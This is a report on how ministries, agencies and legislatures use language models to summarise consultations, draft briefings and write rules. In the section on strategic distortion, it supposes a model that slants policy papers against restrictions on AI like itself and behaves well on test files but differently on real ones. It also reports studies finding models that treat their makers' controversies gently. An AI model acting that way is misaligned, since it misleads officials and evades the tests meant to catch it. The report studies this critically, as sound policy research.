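# Large language models in government briefing, drafting and policy analysis

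## How language models enter the making of policy

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces or classifies text on request. Ministries, agencies and legislatures now use these models to summarise evidence, to sort public comments on their proposals, and to draft briefings, policies and rules. The models appeal to governments partly because there is so much text to read. In a consultation, a government formally invites comments on a proposal and then publishes an account of the responses. The UK government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts the number of public consultations at around 500 a year. A single consultation can draw thousands of replies, which officials or paid contractors would otherwise read one by one.

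Some of the policies that governments prepare with language models concern AI itself, so the models help write or filter assessments of their own technology. Whether this matters depends on how much governments rely on the models, how well the models do the work, and whether their mistakes are biased when the subject is AI.

### What a language model does

A language model learns to predict the next word in a sequence. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) divides the training into three stages. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, then on smaller datasets for particular tasks, and finally adjust it to better match human preferences and safety requirements. To answer a request, the model splits the text it receives into tokens, which are common word fragments,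 and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the choice involves chance, the same request can produce different answers.

Language models summarise, classify and draft in the same way, by producing a probable continuation of the text they are given. For a summary, an official supplies a long text with an instruction, and the model continues with a shorter text. The sentences in the summary are not separately checked against the source unless someone adds a step to do so. For classification, the continuation is only a label, such as "agrees" or "disagrees". Drafting leaves the most for the model to fill in, because the official may supply only a few lines of instruction and the rest has to come from patterns in the training text.

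The same procedure produces fabricated references, which are citations to works that do not exist. Citations have a very regular form (surnames, year, title, journal), so a model can produce a plausible one even when no such work exists. Fourie and colleagues compare a language model to a calculator, except that it returns a plausible continuation of a text rather than a correct number. A false citation therefore reads as fluently as a true one, and a reader has little way to tell them apart without looking the citation up.

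### One file, from 5,000 submissions to two pages

A hypothetical ministry proposes a safety rule for the most capable AI models. Developers would have to report any serious incident within 72 hours of confirming it, and let outside testers examine each new model before release. The ministry consults and receives 5,000 submissions. In one of them, a hospital network engineer supports the rule but wants the 72 hours to run from the first harm. She says an AI system changed the settings on patient monitors and the supplier took three weeks to confirm the fault, and she attaches scanned logs. Her submission enters the policy pipeline, the steps from raw evidence to an official decision: collecting, sorting, summarising, analysing, drafting, briefing and sign-off.

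Material can go missing during collection. Software has to turn web forms, emails and scans into text, and it sometimes fails. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, gathered 42.3 million public comments on US federal rules, but only about 71% were usable because some records could not be reached and some PDFs could not be parsed. The engineer's logs might be lost in the same way. A model that removes copies of a campaign letter could also discard the one copy whose sender had added a paragraph about her own workplace. The minister will still read, correctly, that the ministry received 5,000 submissions, even if some of their content was lost.

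*Consult*, an official record from May 2025, describes a tool that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology built to sort responses to a proposal. A model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then takes the responses in batches, grouped by that label, and generates a list of topics for each batch. Given further requests, it merges similar topics, removes wording that signals a stance, and matches every response to the topics on the final list.

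Suppose the ministry uses a similar sequence. The engineer objects to the 72-hour clause, so the model might label her as disagreeing and batch her response with those from developers who find the clause too strict. It could then merge her point with theirs. After the neutral rewording, the minister would see a topic called "reporting deadline" with 640 responses, but not how many wanted an earlier deadline and how many a later one. Users of Consult can edit any of its outputs, but an official would first have to notice that this distinction was missing.

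Next, a model turns the topics into several pages of prose and has to put them in some order. Ranking by frequency favours points that many people made. The engineer's account of an actual incident is one of only a handful, so it appears far down or is left out, although an expert might have put it first. The model can also change the wording, so that "no release before the tests are complete" becomes "questions about the timing of tests". *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compares summaries of media interviews and product reviews with their sources, and reports a change of framing in about 14.5% to 16% of cases for most of the models it covers and 34.5% for one. Those models are small or old by now, so the figures establish that the effect exists but are a poor guide to its present size.

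At the analysing step, an official asks a model for options, with evidence on their costs. The model can invent a reference, such as a study of testing costs that doesn't exist. Omissions are harder to catch than inventions. In *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, the Institute for Government, a British think tank, warns that models tend to give standard answers and struggle with the newest work in a field. A model may therefore leave out an option that a specialist proposed last month.

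A model's list of options may also include few outright rejections. When Spangher and colleagues had models comment on proposed US rules, 85.9% of GPT-5 mini's claims recommended modifying the proposal, compared with 43.8% of human claims. Only 5.1% of the models' claims opposed a proposal, compared with 30.4% of human claims. Commenting on a rule is a different task from listing options for a minister, so this is only a hint. But a model with the same tendency would seldom suggest withdrawing the rule or banning the releases altogether.

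When officials then use a model to draft the advice, the Institute for Government is concerned that the first draft could favour some political principles over others without making this clear, so that the recommendation rests on assumptions the minister does not share. The model may include a phrase about "not holding back innovation" as background, and an official in a hurry may leave it in. The minister cannot tell from the finished paper whether the phrase reflects the submissions, the officials' judgement or a tendency of the model.

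Officials would cut briefings to two pages even without AI. In New Zealand, The Policy Project's *Writing for Ministers and Cabinet* (2025) gives two pages as the length ministers expect of a short briefing, and advises officials to trim the information and "then trim it again". A UK government template from 2011 limits the discussion section of a ministerial submission to two A4 pages, so that a reader can finish in under five minutes. Civil Service World's *Submissions of authority* criticises the typical submission for offering a small number of options with risks attached, however many permutations the problem has. Officials have always dropped, reworded and ranked information, so a fair assessment would compare a model with the people who would otherwise do the same job, who are not neutral either.

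So the minister signs off on two pages with three options and perhaps five themes. Whether anyone can trace "reporting deadline" back to the engineer depends on what the earlier steps kept. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system for an EU consultation with 4,325 responses, close to the size of the imagined file. The system attaches a verbatim quotation from the source to every point it extracts. Officials can use these quotations to check the extracted points, but not to find points the system missed.

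### Random error, slant and strategic distortion

Some of these losses are random errors, which fall in no particular direction and so tend to cancel over many items. If the model labels 200 supporters of the rule as opponents and about 200 opponents as supporters, the totals barely change. Random errors cancel less well when one group is much larger, because the larger group loses more members to mislabelling. If the model mislabels 10% of 4,000 supporters and 10% of 1,000 opponents, it will count 3,700 supporters and 1,300 opponents, which makes opinion look more evenly divided than it was. Errors also don't cancel for a single submission. If only the engineer reported an incident with patient monitors, a random error that omits it removes the incident from the record.

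Slant is a systematic tilt in one direction, whether or not anyone intended it. In the imagined file, the model might always soften strong demands, turning a call to halt releases into "concerns about testing". Adding more submissions does not cancel this out, because the model tilts each one the same way. People have slants too, but ten officials who divide up the responses will probably not all have the same one. Finke and Casper (2026) make the general point in *Corporate Loyalty* that human biases are diverse, while every copy of a model has the same ones.

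*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) scores, from 0 to 1, how well summaries by a range of models captured individual opinions on two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Opinions from people who saw themselves as a minority scored lower than the rest, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and by about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers compared randomly drawn groups instead, the difference shrank to 0.001 or 0.002, so the original gap reflects a small slant against minority opinions rather than random error. The scores came from another model, trained on human ratings, and their correlation with people's judgements was only about 0.48.

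Strategic distortion is slant that a system produces because the slant serves an aim, either the system's own or that of someone who shaped it. For example, the options paper might leave out compulsory outside tests, which would delay the model maker's next product, because the maker trained or instructed the model to steer readers away from them. Training could also have given the model its own disposition to avoid restrictions on systems like it, without anyone at the company intending this. Mere habit could produce exactly the same paper, so officials cannot determine the cause from the text alone. The cause still matters because officials can measure a habit on test files and correct for it, whereas a system with an aim might behave well on the test files and differently on the real one.

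### Why AI policy is a special case

When the Independent Water Commission reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, its secretariat used a government AI tool to help identify themes in the responses it received. Such a tool can make any of the mistakes described above. But the maker of a language model has little stake in how a government regulates water companies, and no obvious reason to prefer one theme to another.

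In October 2025, Canada's innovation ministry collected more than 64,600 responses to 26 questions in a consultation on its national AI strategy (ISED, 2026). It built a process to classify the responses and identify common themes using models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which sell the technology that the strategy was about. The consultation also took in recommendations from a task force, and BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* lists Joelle Pineau of Cohere among its contributors. Cohere therefore supplied a model used to analyse the responses, had a voice in the advice and stood to gain or lose from the result. Any bias in the analysis could have benefited a supplier, though none of this shows that a model mishandled a response.

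Outsiders cannot always see the overlap. In its record of Consult, DSIT answers "No" to the question about external suppliers, but further down it names the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department ran through Microsoft's Azure service. Both entries may be accurate by the form's definitions, but someone who read only the supplier field would not learn that an OpenAI model sorts the responses.

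The pace of change is a further difficulty in AI policy, separate from anyone's interests. The Institute for Government singles out the field as one that moves fast enough for a well-connected official to have a better sense of what should change than a model usually could.

### Vendor interest and model tendency

A company that sells a language model to government has a commercial interest in any rule that would affect its business, even if every output of the model is faultless. That interest does not always favour weaker rules, since a large developer may welcome a requirement that its smaller rivals can't afford to meet. People often confuse this interest with a tendency of the model, which is a regular lean in its outputs that testers can measure and that can exist without anyone wanting it.

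In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found a bias that is hard to attribute to any one vendor's interest. They asked 11 models to estimate salaries and changed only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one. The estimates rose by about 10%, while actual salaries for the matched jobs differed by under 3%. In a wider comparison of AI jobs with similar non-AI jobs, all 11 models leaned towards AI. Seven of them were open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. A ministry that did so would not need the vendor for daily operation, but any bias in the model would remain. However, estimating salaries is very different from analysing safety rules, and a model that overrates AI jobs does not necessarily underrate AI risks.

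The two overlaps occur together when a model favours its own maker. Finke and Casper gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker's controversies more gently than other companies' controversies. The researchers found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. They leave open whether developers intended this behaviour, caused it by accident, or whether it developed in some other way. A model can also be biased against its maker. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that, on questions about AI's prospects, Claude models favoured Anthropic, GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

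Disclosure and procurement rules can at least partly address a vendor's interest. A tendency in the model requires testing the model on the kind of text it will handle, and changing suppliers may not remove the tendency.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Official records and staff surveys can show who uses which tools and for what, to the extent that departments disclose it and staff admit it. The papers of legislatures and regulators can show the same for bills and rules. Trials and evaluations compare a model's output with that of people doing the same task, usually on subjects other than AI. One can also compare the published accounts of two consultations on AI policy, one where people read the responses and one where models did, to look for differences that deserve closer study. Such a comparison rarely isolates a cause, because the questions and the respondents differ too.

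Case reports about AI policies that officials drafted with AI show what has gone wrong at least once, but not how often. Audits are better at finding slant, because the tester can change one detail of a request, such as a company's name, and see whether the answer changes. Experiments can measure whether the people who read and edit the text correct the slant or adopt it, which determines whether it goes any further. Arguments about threats set out what would have to be true for drafting AI policy with AI to be dangerous, including conditions that nobody has yet observed. Written rules show what a government requires of its officials, but records and surveys are needed to find out whether they comply.

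## What official records and staff surveys show about use in ministries and agencies

The UK government has published a staff survey, official records of its AI tools, ministers' answers in Parliament and, after a freedom of information request, some of one minister's conversations with ChatGPT. Together with press reports, these sources show fairly clearly who has the tools, but much less clearly what text the tools produced. All of this evidence is British, and use may differ a good deal in governments with other suppliers and rules.

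### The staff survey

The UK Cabinet Office surveys civil servants about their work every year. The *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026) received replies from 343,961 people in 102 organisations, a response rate of 59%. A new question asked how much time, if any, they thought they had saved by using AI tools. In the median organisation, 27% of respondents said an hour or more a week.

The 27% is the median of the scores the Cabinet Office calculates for each organisation, so a small agency counts as much as a department with tens of thousands of staff. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026), an article for Civil Service World, incorrectly presents the figure as the share of all respondents. That share could well be lower, because two of the largest departments, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) and the Department for Work and Pensions, both scored 22%.

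The Cabinet Office's summary names only the main departments with the highest and lowest use. Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, a repost of a newspaper story, gives exact figures for several others. It gets the survey's publication date wrong by months, but its figures are consistent with Dunton's article, which puts the Treasury and the business department at 50% or more.

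| Organisation | Respondents who thought AI saved them an hour or more a week | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | 57% | *Civil Service People Survey 2025* |
| Business and Trade | 54% | Head Topics |
| Treasury | 50% | Head Topics |
| Energy Security and Net Zero | 49% | Head Topics |
| Foreign Office | 48% | Head Topics |
| Median organisation | 27% | *Civil Service People Survey 2025* |
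| HMRC | 22% | *Civil Service People Survey 2025* |
| Work and Pensions | 22% | *Civil Service People Survey 2025* |
| Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service | 6.5% | Dunton |

These percentages measure how much time people think they saved, not how many people use AI. An official who has a model draft every briefing, but spends as long checking the drafts as she would have spent writing them, would report no saving. Someone who saves forty minutes a week isn't counted either. So if respondents answered honestly, the share who use the tools is at least as high as these figures and probably higher. The answers don't show whether the savings are real, and the business department's own study found that an AI assistant made some tasks faster and others slower. Respondents also weren't asked what they used the tools for, so an hour saved on meeting notes counts the same as an hour saved on advice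 to a minister.

DSIT, which was in charge of AI policy at the time of the survey, reported the most time saved. Officials who write AI policy may be among the heaviest users, but DSIT also included the Government Digital Service, whose Incubator for AI built the government's own AI tools. The published score does not separate engineers who write code with a model from policy officials who draft with one. Engineers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because half of respondents at the Treasury, which is mainly a policy ministry, reported the same saving.

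Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up DSIT in July 2026. *Machinery of Government changes*, a government fact sheet, shows that AI strategy, public sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced models, moved to the Cabinet Office. *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop's comment for the Institute for Government, explains that the Government Digital Service, along with the Incubator, went to the culture department. The people who write AI policy therefore no longer share a department with the people who build the government's tools, though they are still in the same one as the people responsible for getting civil servants to use AI. The 57% cannot be assumed to hold for the Cabinet Office, which has a different staff.

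The survey is also a year old, and some of it was out of date almost immediately. It ran from 23 September to 21 October 2025. On 20 October, Horton (2025) reported in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* that HMRC had begun giving its staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. HMRC planned 32,000 licences that year and 50,000 in 2026, and required staff to take a 90-minute course before activating one. Most of HMRC's respondents must have answered before they had the tool, so the department's 22% is a poor guide to its staff today.

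HMRC projected from its pilot that it would save two million hours a year. If that figure covers all 50,000 licences, it comes to 40 hours a person a year, slightly less than the survey's threshold of an hour a week. A department could therefore match HMRC's projection even if many of its staff saved too little time to count towards the survey's headline figure.

In the median organisation, 76% of civil servants thought AI was likely to change how they do their current job within five years. Dunton reports a range from 38% at the Scottish Prison Service to 97% at the Scottish charity regulator, which suggests that staff who mostly handle documents expect the largest change.

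### Redbox

Before Copilot, the UK government built its own assistant, Redbox, named after the red briefcases in which ministers carry their papers. Its first users worked close to ministers. In January 2024 Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that Redbox was available in his private office, the small team that handles a minister's papers. It was also available in the private offices of the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, and the civil service's chief operating officer. His answer is in *Ministers' Private Offices* (2024) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The BBC's *AI chatbot for civil servants moves a step closer* reports that the developers wanted Redbox to search government papers and quickly summarise them into briefings, eventually for every civil servant in the country.

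The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT - Redbox*, an official record from April 2025, describes a tool that let officials upload documents, including fairly sensitive ones, and ask for a summary, a shorter version or a redraft in a particular tone. Officials also chose the model, from a list that included OpenAI's GPT-4o, two of Anthropic's Claude 3 models and Google's Gemini. As in its record of Consult, DSIT answered "No" to the question about external suppliers, and named the three companies further down.

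The developers put "the thinnest possible wrapper" around these models because detailed built-in instructions had confused users in unusual cases. That was probably sensible for a general tool, but it also means that a slant in one of the models would have reached the official more or less unchanged. Although the developers tested Redbox before release, DSIT says its purpose was to give access to models, not to evaluate or rank them.

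Redbox could also lose material at the first step, when it converted every upload to plain text. DSIT warns that pictures, headings, tables and footnotes might not survive the conversion. Policy papers often put costs in tables and caveats in footnotes, so an official who asked for a summary of an impact assessment could have received a fluent one based only on the body text.

In February 2025 Redbox had about 2,000 users in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and No 10, the prime minister's office, and was adding around 150 a week. Those users uploaded 7,000 documents that month, or three to four each on average. This is light use for people who work mostly with documents, although DSIT noted that some officials only chatted with the models. The documents uploaded included grant evaluations, invoices and "policies from across the Civil Service". That May a minister listed the same three bodies, plus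 a separate copy run by the business department, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025).

Redbox had 5,330 users at its peak, according to a government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The People Survey's response rate implies a workforce of roughly 580,000 in the organisations it covered, so fewer than one in a hundred civil servants used Redbox even at its peak. But these users were atypical, and a tool that a few thousand people use in No 10, the Cabinet Office and the AI department can affect more policy than one that ten times as many people use to answer letters about tax.

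### Copilot and the specialised tools

The government stopped developing Redbox in the autumn of 2025, as Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reported in mid-October, and the Incubator retired the code in December. According to the press release, development stopped because large technology companies had begun to offer secure assistants inside the software that officials already used, often as part of existing deals with government.

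Using Copilot instead of Redbox must have been cheaper and easier for most departments. But Redbox let officials put the same question to models from three competing companies and compare the answers, which is one of the simplest ways to check for slant. Officials with Copilot use whatever Microsoft supplies under their department's contract. Microsoft, which has much to gain or lose from AI policy, now has a larger say in which model summarises the government's papers.

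The business department kept its own version of Redbox and, according to *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026), replaced the blank chat window with tools for particular jobs. One of them, Submissions Checker, reviews drafts of ministerial submissions, the papers in which officials ask a minister for a decision. Another gathers intelligence on companies, and the team was working on a planner that would draw on precedents from trade negotiations. The department has since become the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and Apolitical's *DBT Assist* confirms that the tools are still in use there.

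Submissions Checker is the clearest documented case of a language model used at the last step before advice reaches a minister. It comments on the advice and leaves the writing to officials. A policy adviser quoted by Dennen and Chernbumroong liked the way it challenged the argument and the evidence, and called it "an independent pair of eyes". This is the view of one satisfied user on the department's own blog, so we can't judge the quality of the comments from it. The checker is also not independent in the way a colleague from another team would be, because any slant it has will affect every submission it checks, and officials who want to avoid having papers sent back will learn to write what it favours.

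Government press and communications staff have a separate tool, also called Assist. *The People Factor*, a government guide to introducing such tools, reports that more than 200 public organisations had it by May 2025, with an adoption rate of 70%. This rate doesn't measure how much of a press release or campaign the model wrote. Communications staff also generally explain policies after others have made them.

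In February 2026, the same week the survey results came out, the Treasury announced an outside group to advise government on expanding the use of AI in departments. According to Dunton, its members include IBM and Faculty AI, which both sell AI services, and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank. The group advises on adoption rather than regulation, but a department that depends on a supplier's tools may find it harder to regulate that supplier.

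### What ministers and their aides asked ChatGPT

Ministers can also use chatbots without involving their officials. In March 2025, New Scientist obtained ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary and the cabinet minister responsible for AI. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that DSIT had refused an earlier request because the history included personal conversations. DSIT released the material once the magazine asked only for what Kyle had written in his official role.

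Much of Kyle's use was harmless, such as asking which podcasts he should appear on and what "quantum" and "antimatter" meant. But he also asked why small businesses in the UK were slow to adopt AI, which is a question of AI policy. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, including limited awareness, a lack of government support, and regulatory and ethical concerns. It described compliance with data protection law as potentially "a significant hurdle".

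OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, would benefit from several of the remedies such a list suggests, since public support for adoption and lighter rules would both bring it customers. That isn't evidence of slant, because a business lobby or a consultant would probably have given Kyle much the same list, and may have written some of the text the model learned from. A better test would be how much weight the model gives to less welcome explanations, such as that many small firms have looked at the tools and found little use for them.

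Nothing in the disclosure shows that the answer affected a policy. A government spokesperson said that Kyle's use of the technology did not replace the comprehensive advice he routinely received from officials. This is only partly reassuring, because DSIT's officials had Redbox by then and could have used an OpenAI model for parts of that advice. Kyle himself had described ChatGPT as "a very good tutor" for subjects he struggled to understand in depth. A minister who learns the background to a subject from a model brings what he learned to every later briefing, and no document records its source.

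In November 2026, the Mail on Sunday published a train passenger's photographs of an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham using ChatGPT on a draft of his speech to the Welsh Labour conference. The aide had asked how to make the speech more "emotive", according to The Straits Times' *PM's speeches are mostly all his own work, says UK government*. A Downing Street spokesperson replied that Burnham writes most of his own speeches and that the aide had "sought feedback on a speech draft that had already been written". The Press Association reported that the final speech did not include ChatGPT's suggestions.

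The Journal's *Burnham writes 'most' of his speeches, Downing Street says* quotes the chatbot recommending the second of two passages because it moved from the miners to their families and then to the wider community. Head Topics reports that the recommended passage was about working men's clubs, choirs and other things that communities lost with their industries. Burnham did speak about working men's clubs and choirs that Saturday. The accounts are compatible if both passages were already in the draft. In that case the model may have contributed no words, but its recommendation still helped decide which passage the audience heard. A model could influence the choice among policy options in the same way, and searching the final text for machine-written sentences would not detect it.

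These two episodes cannot show how often ministers and their aides use language models this way, and a party conference speech is very different from a regulation. Both episodes became public by unusual routes, one because a journalist kept pursuing it and the other because a stranger caught it on camera.

### Tracing a model's part in a particular document

In May 2025 an MP asked the Cabinet Office which units in Downing Street used Redbox and whether officials used AI tools to write submissions to the prime minister. The reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2025), did not list any units or say whether officials used AI in this way. It referred the MP to an answer from January to a question about what No 10's advisers and officials used AI for. That answer, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, begins with AI's place in the government's plans for growth, then names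 the guidance the government draws on.

The government may have been unable to give a full answer even if it had wanted to. DSIT's record shows that Redbox stored what users entered for 30 days, during which nobody, including administrators, could read it. *UK Government use of AI* (2025), a note from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that departments told New Scientist they kept no record of the prompts officials had typed into Redbox. Jon Baines, the firm's data protection specialist, found this surprising and argued that keeping such records can be very important even where the law does not require it.

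There is a reasonable case for deletion, since officials put sensitive papers into Redbox and a permanent archive of them would be a target for theft. But deletion also has the odd effect of making use of the government's own secure tool harder for the public to check than use of a commercial product. The public could read what Kyle asked ChatGPT because his history still existed when New Scientist asked for it. If he had put the same question about small businesses to Redbox, there would have been nothing to release a month later. Officials could also switch between models, so nobody can now establish which company's model summarised a given paper in 2025. A researcher who later found a slant in one of those models could not tell which papers it might have affected.

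Official records also miss unapproved use, because they cover only the tools that departments approve. DSIT wrote in its Redbox record that the Cabinet Office had banned access to ChatGPT. The photographs from the train date from about a year and a half later, and the ban may have ended by then or may never have applied to political aides. Either way, registers of government tools don't show when an official pastes a draft into a personal account. The People Survey probably picks up some of this use, since it covered AI tools in general. But staff may hesitate to tell their employer about it, and the published figures don't separate it from approved use.

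DBT Assist labels text that a model produced and links its claims to the page of the source document. Dennen and Chernbumroong point out that an official who uses an AI summary in a ministerial submission has their own name on it. The official is therefore answerable for the text, and the links help them check it. The minister may see none of this, because the label on the official's screen does not carry over when the official copies the summary into the submission.

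## Legislatures, bills and regulations

Parliaments now give their staff many of the same tools that ministries use, and at least one US department has reportedly begun to draft regulations with a language model. Announcements and official answers show who has the tools and what they are allowed to use them for. To estimate how much text the models produce, researchers have looked for traces of them in what parliaments and agencies publish.

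### From bans to licences

In June 2023 the US House of Representatives banned the free version of ChatGPT and allowed staff only limited use of the paid one, and in March 2024 it banned Copilot as well, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). By September 2025 it had reversed its position on Copilot and planned to offer up to 6,000 licences for a year, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). Technical staff had been testing the product since June, and the rollout to others would continue through November.

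Many AI companies were offering their services to the US government for $1 at the time. Speaker Mike Johnson's office told Axios that the offer extended to Congress, which writes the laws that govern these companies, and that the office was discussing this price. A dollar can't cover the cost of serving thousands of people, so the companies presumably expect to gain in some other way, for instance from customers who later find the tools hard to give up.

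Committees do much of the detailed work on bills. The Committee on House Administration requires them to write plans for using AI before they receive Copilot licences. If committees published those plans, outsiders could see which committees intend to use Copilot on legislation.

In March 2026, Senate administrators approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot for use with Senate data. Each employee could have a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT, and Copilot was also free, according to 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* (2026). Approved uses of Copilot include drafting and editing documents, summarising information, preparing briefing material and doing research. An aide could reasonably read "documents" as including bills and amendments. FedScoop describes the memo as an expansion of earlier policies, which suggests that the Senate already allowed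 some use.

Everyone with a UK parliamentary account can use Copilot Chat, the basic version of Copilot. An official answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *House of Commons* (2025) says that officials often use it to take minutes, summarise and analyse data, and that Parliament keeps no records of how anyone uses it. In April 2026 an MP asked whether Commons officials had used AI to help draft legislation in the past year. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Legislative Drafting* (2026), says that most drafting happens elsewhere. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, part of the Cabinet Office, drafts government bills, and departments generally draft secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under existing acts. Commons officials help individual members with their own bills and with amendments. They have Copilot Chat for this work, but Parliament keeps no records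 of how they use it.

The Commons has also tested AI for processing written questions, which MPs send to departments for an official reply. By late 2025, MPs were submitting over 600 per sitting day, more than double the long-term average, according to the Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026). A gossip column in The Spectator Australia, *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026), reports that Commons clerks blame AI for the increase. AI may be the cause, but the increase began in July 2024, when a general election brought in many new MPs, and the number of questions alone can't show whether AI or the new MPs caused it.

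### Drafting regulations and choosing which to repeal

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that rules should go from idea to a complete draft in 30 days, ready for review by the White House's regulatory office. He said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. According to meeting notes, he also said the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, only one that was "good enough."

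At a demonstration in December 2025, more than 100 staff watched a presenter enter a topic into Gemini and receive what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule. One of them recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text, the part that would bind airlines or railways. Gemini had mainly produced the surrounding explanation, and staff remembered the presenter dismissing most of what goes into such explanations as "word salad". But US law requires agencies to base rules on reasoned decision-making, and agencies show their reasoning in the explanation. A fluent but empty explanation could give a court grounds to strike down the rule.

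The presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the writing and staff to do the rest, including catching its errors. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought the tools were worth trying, but with a lot of scepticism.

The evidence that the plan exists is much stronger than the evidence that the department has carried it out. One staff member who attended a briefing on the matter said the department had used AI to draft a still-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. ProPublica did not establish which parts the model wrote or how much staff changed afterwards. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration knew of no similar plan at other agencies, and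 one thought the claim was mostly marketing.

Most transport rules have nothing to do with AI, but the department also regulates the safety of self-driving cars, including those operated by Google's sister company Waymo. A bias in Gemini towards Google's interests could matter there, although Finke and Casper found no sign that Google's models were more lenient towards Google.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led, proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations, according to a leaked presentation that the Washington Post reported on in July 2025 and ProPublica later recounted. Software would draft the necessary documents and attorneys would edit them. The presentation doesn't show that any agency repealed a rule this way. Using AI to select rules for repeal also carries a different risk from using it to write them. If a model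 wrongly marks a safety rule as unnecessary and the agency repeals it, the protection disappears and critics have no new rule to examine, only the agency's reasons for dropping the old one.

### Estimating how much text models write

Language models use some words and constructions more often than people do. This is hard to distinguish from a writer's own habits in one document, but it shifts word frequencies across thousands of documents. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used these shifts to estimate the share of sentences that a model had written or substantially changed.

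The method starts from two sets of texts of known origin. People wrote the first set before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the researchers had a model generate the second. They compare the word frequencies in both sets, then find the mixture of the two that best fits a newer collection. For a single word, with α as the share of sentences from a model:

observed rate = (1 − α) × human rate + α × model rate

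Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of model sentences. If it appears in 1.4% of sentences in the new collection, the estimated share of model sentences, α, is (1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 10%. Real estimates combine many words, so a change in any one word's popularity affects them less.

Another method needs no machine-written samples. Researchers project a word's frequency forward from the years before ChatGPT and attribute any use above that projection to models. This gives only a minimum, because plenty of machine-written text won't contain the word. The results depend heavily on the method. For Korean journal abstracts in 2026, *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) gives a minimum of 16% from a single word, a minimum of 33% from a set of words and an estimate of 72.1% from a mixture model. Differences between the figures for two kinds of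 text may therefore reflect the methods more than the writers' use of models.

All these methods attribute the change in wording to models, but people also pick up phrases from what they read. Someone who regularly reads machine-written briefings may start to write like them without using a chatbot. The Korean study cites evidence that people are already picking up models' phrases in spoken English.

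### Press releases

Liang and colleagues studied 15,919 press releases by United Nations country teams. They estimated that language models wrote or substantially changed 3.1% of sentences in early 2023 and 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024. The estimate was about 20% for teams in Latin America and the Caribbean, compared with 11% to 14% elsewhere.

These figures are probably somewhat high. When Liang and colleagues tested their method on mixtures of known composition, they estimated 2.5% machine text in a set that had none and 13.1% in a set that had 10%. If the same error applies to the real releases, the share was close to zero in early 2023 and nearer 11% in late 2024. They nevertheless call their results a lower bound, because the method misses machine text that people have edited heavily or that imitates human writing well. The results are a lower bound only if the missed text outweighs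 the overestimate, which their test could not establish. Growth also slowed during 2024, either because most willing users had already started or because newer models were harder to detect.

*The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026) counted em dashes with no space on either side in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. Chatbots often use this kind of dash, but it is unusual in American press releases because standard keyboards have no key for it and the usual press style puts spaces around dashes. The rate stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 per 1,000 characters from 2021 to 2024, then jumped to 0.217 in 2025. The share of releases with at least one such dash rose from about 13% to 24.8%.

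The increase was similar in both parties, and it appeared in offices that had been there throughout. But a new Congress began in January 2025, and new staff may have brought a new style. The data also failed one of the tests Czuma had set in advance for confirming the result, because too many releases still contained the dash from the standard place-and-date line after he had tried to remove it. His further checks suggest that these leftover dashes didn't cause the jump, but he treats the result as exploratory.

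The rate had already risen by about half in the first quarter of 2025, before the House's technical staff began testing Copilot, and it didn't rise further when the wider rollout started that autumn. If models caused the jump, congressional staff were mostly using something other than the House's Copilot licences. The date of an official rollout may therefore be a poor guide to when a legislature starts writing with AI.

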